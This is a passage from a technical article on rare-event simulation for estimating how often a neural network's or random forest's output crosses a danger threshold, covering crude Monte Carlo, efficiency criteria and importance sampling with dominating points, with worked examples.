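# Rare-event simulation for estimating how often a machine learning predictor's output falls in a high-risk set

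## The probability to be estimated and why crude Monte Carlo fails

Rare-event simulation is a branch of computational statistics that estimates the probabilities of very unlikely events by running a model many times on random inputs. Engineers and statisticians developed its methods for queues, communication networks, insurance, finance and machine reliability, where events such as a queue's overflow or an insurer's ruin may occur in one run in a million or fewer. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied them to trained machine learning models. A neural network that recognises pedestrians or steers an aircraft may fail so rarely that a test of ordinary size contains no errors, but whoever has to approve the system still wants to know its error rate.

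Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, state the problem in a form that covers much of this work. There is an input X, a vector of d numbers drawn at random from a known distribution. There is a predictor g, a model that has finished training and turns each input x into a single number g(x). And there is a threshold γ, the level at which the output starts to count as dangerous. The quantity wanted is

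p = P(g(X) ≥ γ),

the probability that a random input lands in the rare-event set S = {x : g(x) ≥ γ}. All the chance is in X, since the same x always yields the same g(x). The distribution of X is an assumption that somebody has to make and defend, and an error there passes straight into p however well the rest of the work goes.

### Gaussian inputs, networks and forests

Bai and colleagues take X to be a Gaussian vector. Its density is proportional to exp(−½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)), which has a single peak at the mean μ. The covariance matrix Σ sets each coordinate's spread and how the coordinates vary together. Points of equal density lie on ellipsoids around μ. In the standard case, with mean zero and Σ the identity matrix, the ellipsoids are spheres and the density depends only on distance from the origin. The method also extends to mixtures, in which X is drawn from one of several Gaussians picked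 at random.

They consider two kinds of model for g. One is a ReLU network, which passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and then replaces every negative entry with zero. This last operation, max(z, 0), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If we fix which units output zero, every remaining step is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The input space therefore splits into flat-sided regions, one for each pattern of zero and non-zero units that some input produces, and g is linear on each region. Such a function is called piecewise linear.

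A random forest is a weighted average of decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of tests of the form xᵢ ≤ a to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output as a number. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, so each tree is constant on each of its boxes. The forest is constant wherever boxes from all the trees overlap. It is therefore piecewise constant, which is the special case of piecewise linear in which every slope is zero.

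A case small enough to solve by hand is useful for checking any method. Let X be standard Gaussian in two dimensions and let

g(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(−x₁, 0).

This network has two ReLU units, and its last layer adds their outputs. At least one unit is always at zero, and the sum is |x₁|. With γ = 4, the rare-event set consists of two half-planes, x₁ ≥ 4 and x₁ ≤ −4, and x₂ has no effect. Hence p = 2P(N(0,1) ≥ 4) ≈ 6.33×10⁻⁵, or about one input in 15,800. Since p can be calculated without simulation, we can use it to check a simulation's estimate. The two half-planes are separate and equally likely, and a poorly designed method can find one and miss the other.

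### Where such probabilities arise

Bai and colleagues name four settings that lead to a probability of this form, and they fit it unevenly.

The closest fit is the robustness of a classifier around one input. Suppose the classifier computes a score gᵢ(x) for each of K categories and outputs the category with the highest score, and suppose it puts some input x₀ in the right category, c. Let X be x₀ plus random noise. The chance that the noise changes the answer is P(g(X) ≠ c), where the output is a label and there is no threshold. Bai and colleagues bring it into line by defining

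g̃(x) = max over i ≠ c of gᵢ(x), minus g_c(x),

which is the best score among the wrong categories minus the score of the right one. Apart from ties, the classifier errs exactly when g̃(x) ≥ 0, so the probability becomes P(g̃(X) ≥ 0). Most classification networks end in a softmax, a formula that converts scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. It keeps the scores in the same order, though, so the analyst can drop it without changing any decision.

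Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had used the same function in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They proposed estimating the probability of a violation instead of formally verifying whether any input in a given region violates a given property. Knowing that such an input exists doesn't show whether violations are common or extremely rare, and proving that none exists was infeasible for networks of the size that many applications use. A violation probability of exactly zero corresponds to a verified network, and anything above zero measures how far the network falls short. Their motivating example was a network that picks one of five steering decisions, such as "hard left", to keep an unmanned aircraft clear of a second aircraft. The example comes with ten safety properties, each written as a function s such that s(x) ≥ 0 means a violation.

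Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a closely related measure, which counts a network as probabilistically robust if it is robust with probability at least 1 − ε under the input distribution. They argued that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, and that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That premise fails when someone is deliberately searching for a bad input. A probability of one in a billion then offers little reassurance, and the worst-case question is again the right one.

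Physical systems with a learned component fit this formulation less closely. In a driver-assistance system, the predictor g may turn camera or laser readings into a list of objects, and further software h decides when to brake. If h(g(x)) is the speed difference at collision, a proxy for injury severity, the probability of interest is P(h(g(X)) ≥ γ) for some speed γ. This threshold is easy to interpret, and a safety engineer may well want the probability at several values of it. But h is often random itself, and its structure can be quite unlike that of g. Bai and colleagues leave h out and study P(g(X) ≥ γ) as an acknowledged first step, which simplifies the problem considerably.

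In other problems, the predictor is trained to approximate a system too complicated to analyse, such as a hospital queue with several classes of patient and intricate priority rules, where the event is a period of very high occupancy. An analyst simulates the system on a set of inputs, records which ones lead to the event, and trains a network to distinguish them from the rest. The set {x : g(x) ≥ γ}, with γ = 0.5 for instance, then approximates the true dangerous set, and p approximates the true probability. The accuracy of these approximations depends on the training, and more sampling from g cannot improve it.

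The last setting is the checking of classifiers for a rare category, say a kind of record that makes up one in a hundred thousand. Write y(X) = 1 if a human annotator would put the item in the category and g(X) = 1 if the classifier does. A common score for such a classifier is the F-measure,

F_α = P(y(X) = 1, g(X) = 1) / [αP(g(X) = 1) + (1 − α)P(y(X) = 1)],

with α between 0 and 1. When the category is rare and the classifier is good, all three probabilities in the formula are tiny, and random sampling wastes most of the annotators' time on items that belong to neither group. Only P(g(X) = 1) is a property of the predictor alone, however. The other two involve the human label, for which nobody has a formula, so the methods for P(g(X) ≥ γ) supply one ingredient of the score and leave the others to be found in some other way.

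### A boundary that nobody has written down

The older applications of rare-event simulation had an advantage that is easy to overlook. Take a queue with a single server. In the recursion that Lam (2021), in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, uses as a teaching example, each customer's waiting time follows from that of the customer before:

Wₜ = max(Wₜ₋₁ + Xₜ, 0),

where Xₜ is the previous customer's service time minus the gap until the next arrival. Start from an empty queue, substitute each line into the next, and the result is

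W_T = max(0, X_T, X_T + X_{T−1}, …, X_T + … + X₁).

For a positive γ, customer T waits at least γ exactly when one of these T sums reaches γ. Each condition describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The analyst can list all T half-spaces and work out on paper which one the random inputs are most likely to fall in. A portfolio of fixed holdings is simpler still, because its loss is a weighted sum of the assets' returns and the event "loss at least γ" is a single half-space.

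The rare-event set of a ReLU network is also made of flat-sided pieces, but the weights define them only implicitly. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of zero and non-zero units, which is more than 10³⁰ for a hundred units. Most patterns never occur for any input when d is small. Finding which patterns occur, and which of those allow an output above γ, is a hard search problem. Bai and colleagues say this search distinguishes their problem from earlier work that also cut rare-event sets along half-spaces, because in that work the half-spaces were given.

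The problem is harder when the tester also lacks access to the weights. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) treats systems whose internal logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse. The tester knows the input distribution, can change it, and can observe the output, but has no other information or access.

### Crude Monte Carlo and its price

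One method needs no knowledge of the boundary. Crude Monte Carlo draws N independent inputs X₁, …, X_N from the distribution of X, runs the predictor on each, and reports the fraction that hits the rare-event set:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(g(Xᵢ) ≥ γ),

where the indicator I equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p. It works for any predictor and any number of input dimensions. The trouble is its spread.

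A single indicator equals 1 with probability p, so it has mean p and variance p(1 − p). For a tiny p the absolute size of an error says little: being off by 0.001 is excellent when p is 0.3 and worthless when p is 10⁻⁵. The useful measure is the relative error, the standard deviation of one sample's contribution divided by the probability being estimated. For crude Monte Carlo this is

RE = √(p(1 − p)) / p = √((1 − p)/p),

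which is close to 1/√p when p is small. Its square is the relative variance, roughly 1/p. (Terms vary here, and Arief and colleagues give the name "relative error" to the squared quantity.) Averaging N independent samples divides the standard deviation by √N, so the estimate has a standard error of RE/√N as a fraction of p.

In the two-ReLU example, RE is about 126. A standard error of 10% of p requires RE/√N = 0.1, so N = 100 × (1 − p)/p, or about 1.58 million runs.

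Often one wants a guarantee instead of a standard error: the estimate should miss p by more than a fraction ε of p with probability at most δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large deviation by the variance, gives

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ Var(p̂)/(ε²p²) = RE²/(Nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as

N ≥ RE²/(δε²).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound requires 31.6 million runs for the example. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so it asks for more runs than most distributions need. The usual normal approximation gives about 6.1 million. In both cases N is proportional to 1/p, and better inequalities change only the constant.

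The table shows what happens to the two-ReLU network as the threshold rises.

| Threshold γ | Probability p | Relative error | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.70×10⁻³ | 19 | 37,000 |
| 4 | 6.33×10⁻⁵ | 126 | 1.58 million |
| 5 | 5.73×10⁻⁷ | 1,320 | 174 million |
| 6 | 1.97×10⁻⁹ | 22,500 | 50.7 billion |

A computer can evaluate two ReLU units a million times almost instantly, so crude Monte Carlo is a sensible choice at γ = 4. If each run were instead a driving simulation that took one second to compute, the same 1.58 million runs would take 18 days, and the 50.7 billion runs at γ = 6 would take 1,600 years.

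Researchers do use crude sampling when the predictor is fast to run and the event is not too rare. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) studies earth slopes whose soil strength varies from place to place, and uses a trained network in place of the full calculation of whether a slope fails. Of four million random soil fields, about 2,800 led to failure, enough to estimate the failure probability as 7.0×10⁻⁴ with a narrow interval of 6.8 to 7.3×10⁻⁴. That interval covers only sampling error. A different network in the same study, trained using the physics of the problem, gave 9.1×10⁻⁴ from 300 samples with importance sampling, with an interval of 6.5 to 12.0×10⁻⁴. The two results are compatible, and the narrower interval is not evidence of which network is closer to a real slope.

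### When no run hits

If N runs of the predictor produce no hits, the crude Monte Carlo estimate is p̂ = 0. The probability of this is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). For the two-ReLU network at γ = 4, it is 53% with 10,000 runs. The first hit takes 1/p runs on average, and *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the same scaling.

In *Rare-Event Simulation Without Variance Reduction*, Bai, Lam and Engelke (2022) used crude Monte Carlo to estimate the probability that the average of ten standard Gaussian numbers exceeds 1.5, which is 1.05×10⁻⁶. They computed a thousand estimates, each from a million runs. The standard deviation of these estimates was 1.05×10⁻⁶, as large as the probability itself, and over 30% of them were exactly zero. An importance sampling scheme, which draws from a distribution shifted towards the event and reweights the results, had a standard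 deviation of 2.39×10⁻⁹ with the same number of runs. When they raised the threshold to 2, the probability fell to 1.27×10⁻¹⁰ and all thousand crude estimates were zero, as expected when a billion runs in total produce about 0.13 hits on average.

If N runs produce no hits, they still give an upper confidence limit on p. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains the reasoning for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. The limit at level 1 − α is the largest p for which the probability of no hits is at least α. Solving (1 − p)^N = α gives 1 − α^(1/N). For 95% confidence this is very nearly 3/N, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). Ten thousand runs of the two-ReLU network without a hit therefore support the claim that p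 is below 3×10⁻⁴. This is true, but the limit is almost five times the actual probability. Lowering the limit to the actual value, 6.33×10⁻⁵, would take some 47,000 runs without a hit, and the chance of seeing no hits in that many runs is only 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to road tests of self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that these cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts the distance at 275 million miles without a fatal accident, for a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the benchmark rate per mile, 1.09×10⁻⁸, gives the same figure.

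### Why a bigger budget does not catch up

One might hope to keep pace with rarer events by letting the budget grow. For Gaussian inputs and piecewise linear predictors this fails, because p falls too fast. To raise the output of a piecewise linear function to γ, the input has to travel a distance that grows in proportion to γ, and the Gaussian density shrinks exponentially in the square of the distance. Bai and colleagues make this precise. If a is the most likely input in the rare-event set, then

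−log p = (1 + o(1)) · ½(a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) as γ → ∞,

where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero. In the two-ReLU example a is (4, 0) or equally (−4, 0), and the formula gives 8 where the true value of −log p is 9.67. On the scale of probabilities that is a factor of five, so the formula describes the rate of decay and is too coarse to serve as an estimate. A sharper approximation, which Lam uses for a single Gaussian number, is P(N(0,1) > γ) ≈ e^(−γ²/2)/(γ√(2π)). It implies that the relative variance of crude Monte Carlo grows in proportion to γe^(γ²/2).

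Arief and colleagues state the consequence as a proposition. Suppose that p decays exponentially in γ while the number of runs N grows only polynomially in γ, like γ² or γ¹⁰. Then for every ε between 0 and 1,

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) → 1 as γ → ∞.

In words, the crude estimate becomes certain to miss by more than any fixed percentage below 100. The number of runs N grows only polynomially while p decays exponentially, so Np, the expected number of hits, goes to zero. Because hits come in whole numbers, there are either none or at least one. With none, the estimate is 0, which is off by 100%. With at least one, the estimate is at least 1/N, which is 1/(Np) times p and therefore far too high. The effect already appears with the 10,000 runs above, where the estimate must be a multiple of 10⁻⁴ and the nearest multiple to 6.33×10⁻⁵ is off by 58%. The Chebyshev bound cannot prove that crude Monte Carlo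 fails in this way, because it gives a sufficient number of runs but leaves open whether fewer might do.

For the two-ReLU network, even γ¹⁰ runs become too few as γ grows. At γ = 4, that is about a million runs, with 66 expected hits. At γ = 6, it is 60 million runs with 0.12 expected hits, and at γ = 8, it is more than a billion runs with roughly a 1 in 750,000 chance of at least one hit.

### What counts as an efficient estimator

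Alternatives to crude Monte Carlo replace the indicator with a random quantity Z that also has mean p but a smaller variance. In importance sampling, for example, Z is the indicator multiplied by a weight that corrects for sampling from a different distribution. To evaluate such estimators, theorists consider a family of problems, one for each γ, in which p goes to zero, and compare the second moment E[Z²] with p². The relative variance is E[Z²]/p² − 1, and since a variance is never negative, E[Z²] is at least p².

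Bounded relative error, the stricter of the two standard criteria, holds if E[Z²]/p² stays below some fixed number however large γ becomes. The number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy is then also bounded, so an event of probability 10⁻¹² may need no more runs than one of probability 10⁻⁴.

The weaker and more common criterion is logarithmic efficiency, also called asymptotic optimality. Bai and colleagues adopt it in the form

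lim (γ → ∞) log E[Z²] / log p = 2.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, state the condition for logarithmic efficiency as a lower limit of at least 2 for the ratio log E[Z²] / log p, which is equivalent because the ratio cannot exceed 2 when p is below 1. The value 2 means that E[Z²] shrinks at the same exponential rate as p². For crude Monte Carlo, Z is an indicator, so Z² = Z, E[Z²] = p and the ratio is 1 at every threshold. According to *On the Efficient Simulation of the Left-Tail of the Sum* (2017), a logarithmically efficient estimator needs a number of runs that grows more slowly than p^(−ε) for every positive ε, whereas crude Monte Carlo needs on the order of p⁻¹ runs.

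*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, gives an example of an estimator that is logarithmically efficient but has unbounded relative error. Rewritten in terms of γ, the example has p = e^(−ηγ) with η > 0, and the estimator's variance is q(γ)e^(−2ηγ), where q is a polynomial. The relative variance is q(γ), which grows without limit, so the relative error is unbounded. But the logarithm of q(γ) is negligible beside 2ηγ, so the ratio of logarithms tends to 2 and the estimator is logarithmically efficient. This growth in relative variance can be tolerable. For the two-ReLU network, an estimator with relative variance γ² would reach a 10% standard error in 1,600 runs at γ = 4 and 3,600 at γ = 6, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need 1.58 million and 50.7 billion. According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the best available estimators in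 queueing and finance are often logarithmically efficient without having bounded relative error.

Both criteria describe a limit, so they need care when applied to one trained model at one threshold. They allow any constant factor. An estimator whose relative variance is a million at every γ has bounded relative error, but at γ = 4 it would do far worse than crude Monte Carlo, whose relative variance there is about 15,800. The criteria also ignore computing time, as L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out, which matters if a method has to solve a long optimisation problem before it draws its first sample. Even when the true variance is small, the variance computed from the samples may be far from it. A reliable error bar requires control over moments higher than the second, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues observe that in rare-event problems the variance is often harder to estimate than the mean.

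The limit γ → ∞ may not be meaningful for a given predictor. A random forest has a largest possible output, and p is exactly zero once γ exceeds it. Bai and colleagues' result on the decay of p assumes that p is positive at every threshold, which is false for any forest. In the robustness problem, the threshold stays at zero and p shrinks because the noise around x₀ shrinks. The older large-deviations literature suits that problem better because it kept the set fixed and rescaled the random input. Bai and colleagues let the threshold grow because it represents how severe the event is in a safety test.

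*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that variance-based criteria are too strict. It proposes looking directly at the probability that an estimate has a large relative error. Logarithmic efficiency implies the strong form of this property, but the converse is false. The paper gives several importance sampling estimators that fail the variance test yet are close to p with high probability. This is possible because a huge weight that almost never occurs can greatly inflate the variance while leaving nearly every estimate accurate.

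## Shifting the input distribution to the most likely dangerous inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that reaches the rare-event set often, and then gives each draw a weight that undoes the change. Write f for the density of X and f̃ for the density of the new distribution, the proposal. A draw X̃ from f̃ contributes

Z = I(g(X̃) ≥ γ) · L(X̃), with L(x) = f(x)/f̃(x),

and the estimate of p is the average of N such contributions. The weight L is the likelihood ratio. If an input is a thousand times more common under the proposal than in the original distribution, a hit there counts as a thousandth of a hit.

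The weights make the estimator unbiased. With Ẽ for the expectation over draws from f̃,

Ẽ[Z] = ∫ I(g(x) ≥ γ) · (f(x)/f̃(x)) · f̃(x) dx = ∫ I(g(x) ≥ γ) f(x) dx = p.

The two factors f̃(x) cancel only where f̃(x) is positive, so the proposal f̃ must be positive at every dangerous input where f is positive. It may be zero at inputs that are not dangerous, because they add zero to the estimate whatever their weight.

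A similar calculation gives the second moment, which decides how many runs the method needs:

Ẽ[Z²] = ∫ I(g(x) ≥ γ) f(x)²/f̃(x) dx = E[I(g(X) ≥ γ) L(X)].

The last expectation is over the original distribution of X. It equals p times the average weight of a dangerous input drawn from that distribution. Since the second moment cannot be lower than p², a good proposal has weights close to p at typical dangerous inputs.

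### The zero-variance proposal

One proposal makes the weight exactly p at every dangerous input:

f*(x) = I(g(x) ≥ γ) f(x)/p.

This is the distribution of X given that the event has happened. Every draw from it is a hit with weight p, so Z has zero variance and a single run would give p exactly. But as Dieker and Mandjes (2003) point out in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, the weight depends on the unknown probability. Drawing from f* is also difficult. The obvious way, sampling from f until an input lands in the set, takes 1/p draws on average, which is no better than crude Monte Carlo.

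The formula is still a useful target. It implies that a proposal should concentrate where dangerous inputs are most likely, sampling them roughly in proportion to their probability under the original input distribution.

### Moving the mean of a Gaussian

For a Gaussian X with mean μ and covariance Σ, the dangerous inputs cluster around the one with the highest density, a, because the density falls off quickly beyond it. A simple approximation to f* is the proposal N(a, Σ), which keeps the covariance and moves the mean to a. If the boundary of the rare-event set S is nearly flat around a, about half of the draws land in S, however small p is.

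The likelihood ratio takes a convenient form. Let D² = (a−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a−μ), the squared distance from the mean to a in the units set by Σ. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other and expanding the squares gives

L(x) = exp(−½D²) · exp(−(a−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−a)).

The first factor is a constant, and it is close to p on the exponential scale. The second depends on which side of a hyperplane x lies. Consider the half-space

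H_a = {x : (a−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−a) ≥ 0},

whose boundary passes through a and is tangent there to the surface of equal density. On H_a the second factor is at most 1, so the weight never exceeds exp(−½D²). On the other side, the weight grows exponentially with the distance from the hyperplane and has no upper limit. Large weights do no harm at inputs that are safe, since those contribute zero. They matter if part of S lies on the wrong side.

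A proposal can produce hits often and still give a high-variance estimate. For example, a standard Gaussian variable is at least 4 with probability 3.17×10⁻⁵. With a proposal centred at 4, half of the draws are hits and the relative variance is 4.5. With a proposal centred at 8, more than 99.99% of the draws are hits, but the relative variance is about 11,000. Most of the event's probability lies just above 4. Draws from the second proposal rarely land there, and those that do have a weight close to 1, over 30,000 times the probability being estimated. A 10% standard error requires 450 runs with the first proposal and 1.1 million with the second.

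When S is convex, a single shift to a is enough, because all of S lies in H_a. Suppose some dangerous x were outside H_a. By convexity, the whole segment from a to x would be dangerous. But points on the segment near a would be closer to the mean than a is, so a would not be the most likely dangerous input, which contradicts how a was chosen.

A single shift may still be efficient when the set is not convex. Dieker and Mandjes derived conditions for this in the limit where the random input concentrates around its mean while the set stays fixed. For a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance in every direction, their criterion reduces to requiring that every dangerous input be at least 2‖a‖ from −a. The ball of that radius around −a touches the hyperplane at a and curves away from it. The set can therefore extend somewhat past the hyperplane far to the sides of a, where the low density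 of X compensates for the large weights.

The two-ReLU network with γ = 4 is far from meeting this criterion. If a = (4, 0), the other most likely dangerous input is −a, the centre of the ball. Dieker and Mandjes also prove that no single shift can be logarithmically efficient when two points tie for most likely, so choosing a different a does not help.

Shifting the mean to a compromise between two regions can also fail. In an example from Dieker and Mandjes, the input is the average of n standard Gaussian vectors in the plane, and the rare event is that the first coordinate reaches 3/2 or the second reaches 1. Among single shifts, the one for which the required number of runs has the slowest exponential growth in n moves the mean to (1/6, 2/3), outside the rare-event set. Dieker and Mandjes ran a billion simulations with this shift at n = 50, where the event's probability is at most about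 7.7×10⁻¹³, and none landed in the set.

### Dominating points and the mixture

The remedy is to cover S with several half-spaces and to give each one its own shifted Gaussian. Bai and colleagues define the dominating points of S as a collection A of points that meets three conditions:

- Every dangerous input lies in the half-space H_a of at least one a in A.
- Each a in A is the most likely dangerous input within its own half-space.
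- Removing any point from A breaks one of these conditions.

The second condition holds for any dangerous a, since a has the highest density in H_a. On each piece of a piecewise linear predictor, the inputs with g(x) ≥ γ form a convex set that lies in H_a, where a is the set's most likely point. The regions H_a for these points together cover S, and removing any redundant points leaves a valid collection. The number of dominating points r therefore need not exceed the number of linear pieces that reach the threshold. A set may have more than one valid collection, and the guarantees below hold for any of them.

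With the points a₁, …, a_r in hand, the proposal is the mixture

f̃ = (1/r) · [N(a₁, Σ) + … + N(a_r, Σ)].

To draw from it, pick one of the r points with equal probability and add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The weight must use the density of the whole mixture, whichever point the draw started from:

L(x) = r · exp(−½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)) / Σᵢ exp(−½(x−aᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−aᵢ)).

Every term in the denominator is positive, so keeping only the i-th term can only raise the ratio. On the half-space beyond aᵢ this gives

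L(x) ≤ r · exp(−½Dᵢ²),

where Dᵢ is the distance from the mean to aᵢ. Since the half-spaces cover S, the weight is now bounded at every dangerous input.

*Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) applied this method to neural networks and random forests with standard Gaussian inputs. Bai and colleagues extended it to general Gaussian inputs and proved that it is efficient.

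### The two-ReLU network again

For g(x) = |x₁| and γ = 4, the dominating points are (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Each simulation run tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, adds standard Gaussian noise and checks whether |x₁| ≥ 4. About half of the runs are hits, against one in 15,800 for crude Monte Carlo. The likelihood ratio simplifies to

L(x) = e⁸/cosh(4x₁), where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2.

A hit at the edge of the set contributes 2e⁻⁸, or 6.7×10⁻⁴, which is about ten times p. The contribution shrinks by a factor of roughly 50 for each unit x₁ moves further out.

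For the second moment we need E[I(|X₁| ≥ 4) L(X)]. The two half-planes contribute equally, and for x₁ ≥ 4 the smaller exponential in cosh(4x₁) is negligible, so that L(x) ≈ 2e^(8−4x₁). Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density and completing the square,

Ẽ[Z²] ≈ 4e⁸ ∫ φ(x) e^(−4x) dx over x ≥ 4 = 4e¹⁶ P(N(0,1) ≥ 8) ≈ 2.21×10⁻⁸.

Dividing by p² = 4.01×10⁻⁹ gives 5.5, so the relative variance is about 4.5. A standard error of 10% requires 4.5/0.01, or about 450 runs.

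The same calculation works at other thresholds, with 4e^(γ²) P(N(0,1) ≥ 2γ) as the second moment.

| Threshold γ | Relative variance of the mixture estimator | Runs for a 10% standard error, mixture | Runs for a 10% standard error, crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 340 | 37,000 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 450 | 1.58 million |
| 5 | 5.7 | 570 | 174 million |
| 6 | 6.9 | 690 | 50.7 billion |

For a large threshold γ, the ratio Ẽ[Z²]/p² is close to γ√(π/2), so the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to γ, while p falls like e^(−γ²/2). The estimator is logarithmically efficient, although its relative error is not bounded.

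### The efficiency theorem

Theorem 4.2 of Bai and colleagues shows that this behaviour holds for a wide class of predictors. Suppose that X is Gaussian, g is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, and P(g(X) ≥ γ) > 0 for every γ. Then Ẽ[Z²]/p² grows at most polynomially in γ for the mixture over all dominating points, and the estimator is logarithmically efficient.

The proof first bounds the second moment from above. Number the dominating points so that a₁ is the nearest to the mean. Every dangerous input lies in some half-space, where the weight is at most r·exp(−½Dᵢ²), and this is no more than r·exp(−½D₁²). Put that bound into the formula for the second moment:

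Ẽ[Z²] = E[I(g(X) ≥ γ) L(X)] ≤ r · exp(−½D₁²) · p.

Dividing by p² leaves r·exp(−½D₁²)/p, so we still need to show that p is not much smaller than exp(−½D₁²). The large-deviations result from the previous section, Corollary 4.3 of the same paper, gives −log p = (1 + o(1)) · ½D₁². The factors exp(−½D₁²) and p in the bound therefore both shrink at the exponential rate of p, so their product shrinks at the rate of p², as logarithmic efficiency requires.

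Proving polynomial growth requires a sharper estimate, because an error of o(1) in the exponent can amount to a factor larger than any polynomial. Bai and colleagues split S into finitely many polyhedra, one for each linear piece. As γ rises, the only face of each polyhedron that moves is the one where the output equals γ. For large γ, the nearest point moves along a straight line and stays on the same faces. Dropping all the other faces enlarges the set, which gives an upper bound on the probability. Keeping only a small neighbourhood of fixed size around the nearest point gives a lower bound. Both bounds equal exp(−½D₁²) up to polynomial factors in γ.

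In the two-ReLU example at γ = 4, the bound on Ẽ[Z²]/p² is 2e⁻⁸/p ≈ 10.6, about twice the true value of 5.5.

The factor r comes from splitting the draws. Each component of the mixture receives 1/r of them, so inputs near aᵢ are about r times scarcer than under a proposal devoted to aᵢ alone, and their weights are about r times larger. The effect on the relative variance depends on how the probability is spread over the regions. In the two-ReLU network, each half-plane accounts for half of p. The second moment is four times that of the problem with one half-plane, but so is p², so the relative variance is 4.5 in both cases. Splitting the draws does increase the relative variance when one region holds nearly all the probability, because most of the draws then go to regions that contribute little to p.

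An experiment in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* shows how adding dominating points to the mixture can widen the confidence interval. It estimates the probability that a random walk of ten Gaussian steps exceeds a given level at some point, an event with ten dominating points, one for each step. In the rarest case, with a probability near 9×10⁻⁸ and 10,000 samples, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was 0.52×10⁻⁸ with the two nearest points in the mixture and 1.12×10⁻⁸ with all ten, an increase by a factor of 2.15. If the added points contributed nothing to p, the relative variance would grow about fivefold and the interval by a factor of about √5, or 2.24. In the least rare case, where the further points carry more of the probability, the interval grew only by a factor of about 1.6.

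Trained predictors can have many more dominating points. For noise around one correctly classified record in a data set with ten input features, Bai and colleagues found 53 for a random forest and 217 for a small neural network. Equal weights are convenient but not required, because any fixed positive weights αᵢ that sum to 1 preserve logarithmic efficiency, with 1/αᵢ replacing r in the bound for region i. An analyst could therefore take more draws around the nearest points.

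The polynomial in the theorem can also be large. Its degree depends on how many faces of the set meet at the nearest point, which can be as many as the number of inputs d. For example, a ReLU network can compute g(x) = min(x₁, …, x₁₀) exactly. With standard Gaussian inputs and γ = 1, the rare-event set is a corner with its tip at (1, …, 1), and p is about 10⁻⁸. The set is convex, so one shifted Gaussian is enough, but only one draw in 1,024 lands in the set. The ten coordinates are independent, so Ẽ[Z²]/p² is the tenth power of the value for a single coordinate, 2.46¹⁰ or about 8,000. A 10% standard error therefore takes about 800,000 runs, compared with ten billion for crude Monte Carlo and a few hundred in the two-ReLU example. For the minimum of d inputs, the relative variance grows like γ^d when γ is large.

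The theorem assumes that the mixture contains every dominating point. If the mixture omits one, the estimator is still unbiased, but its estimates can be far too low with no visible sign of error.

### Forests and other bounded outputs

Theorem 4.2 requires p to be positive at every threshold. A random forest's output has a maximum, so p is zero at any threshold above it. The theorem therefore excludes every forest and covers only one of the two kinds of model in the paper's title. The maximum is at most the weighted average of the trees' largest leaf values, and it can be lower because the input regions of those leaves may not all overlap.

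Any network with a clipped output fails the condition in the same way, and so does one that ends in a softmax, because softmax outputs never exceed 1. With two categories, the analyst can fix the softmax case by using the scores that enter the softmax. The softmax output for one category is at least γ exactly when its score exceeds the other by at least log(γ/(1−γ)), which goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. The theorem then applies if the difference between the scores has no upper limit.

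For a forest, the event has to become rare in some other way, and the natural choice is to hold γ fixed and shrink the spread of the input, as in the robustness problem. Bai and colleagues do this in their forest experiments, where they vary only the input variance. Their theorem does not cover that limit, but the bound on the second moment still applies, and a short additional argument completes the proof.

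Let X have mean μ and covariance σ²Σ, with σ going to zero, and suppose that μ is at a positive distance from S. Changing σ rescales all distances equally, so the dominating points stay where they are. With Dᵢ still measured in the units of Σ, the mixture of the N(aᵢ, σ²Σ) satisfies

Ẽ[Z²] ≤ r · exp(−D₁²/(2σ²)) · p.

An upper bound on p follows from the half-spaces that cover S. Each has probability at most exp(−D₁²/(2σ²)), so p ≤ r·exp(−D₁²/(2σ²)).

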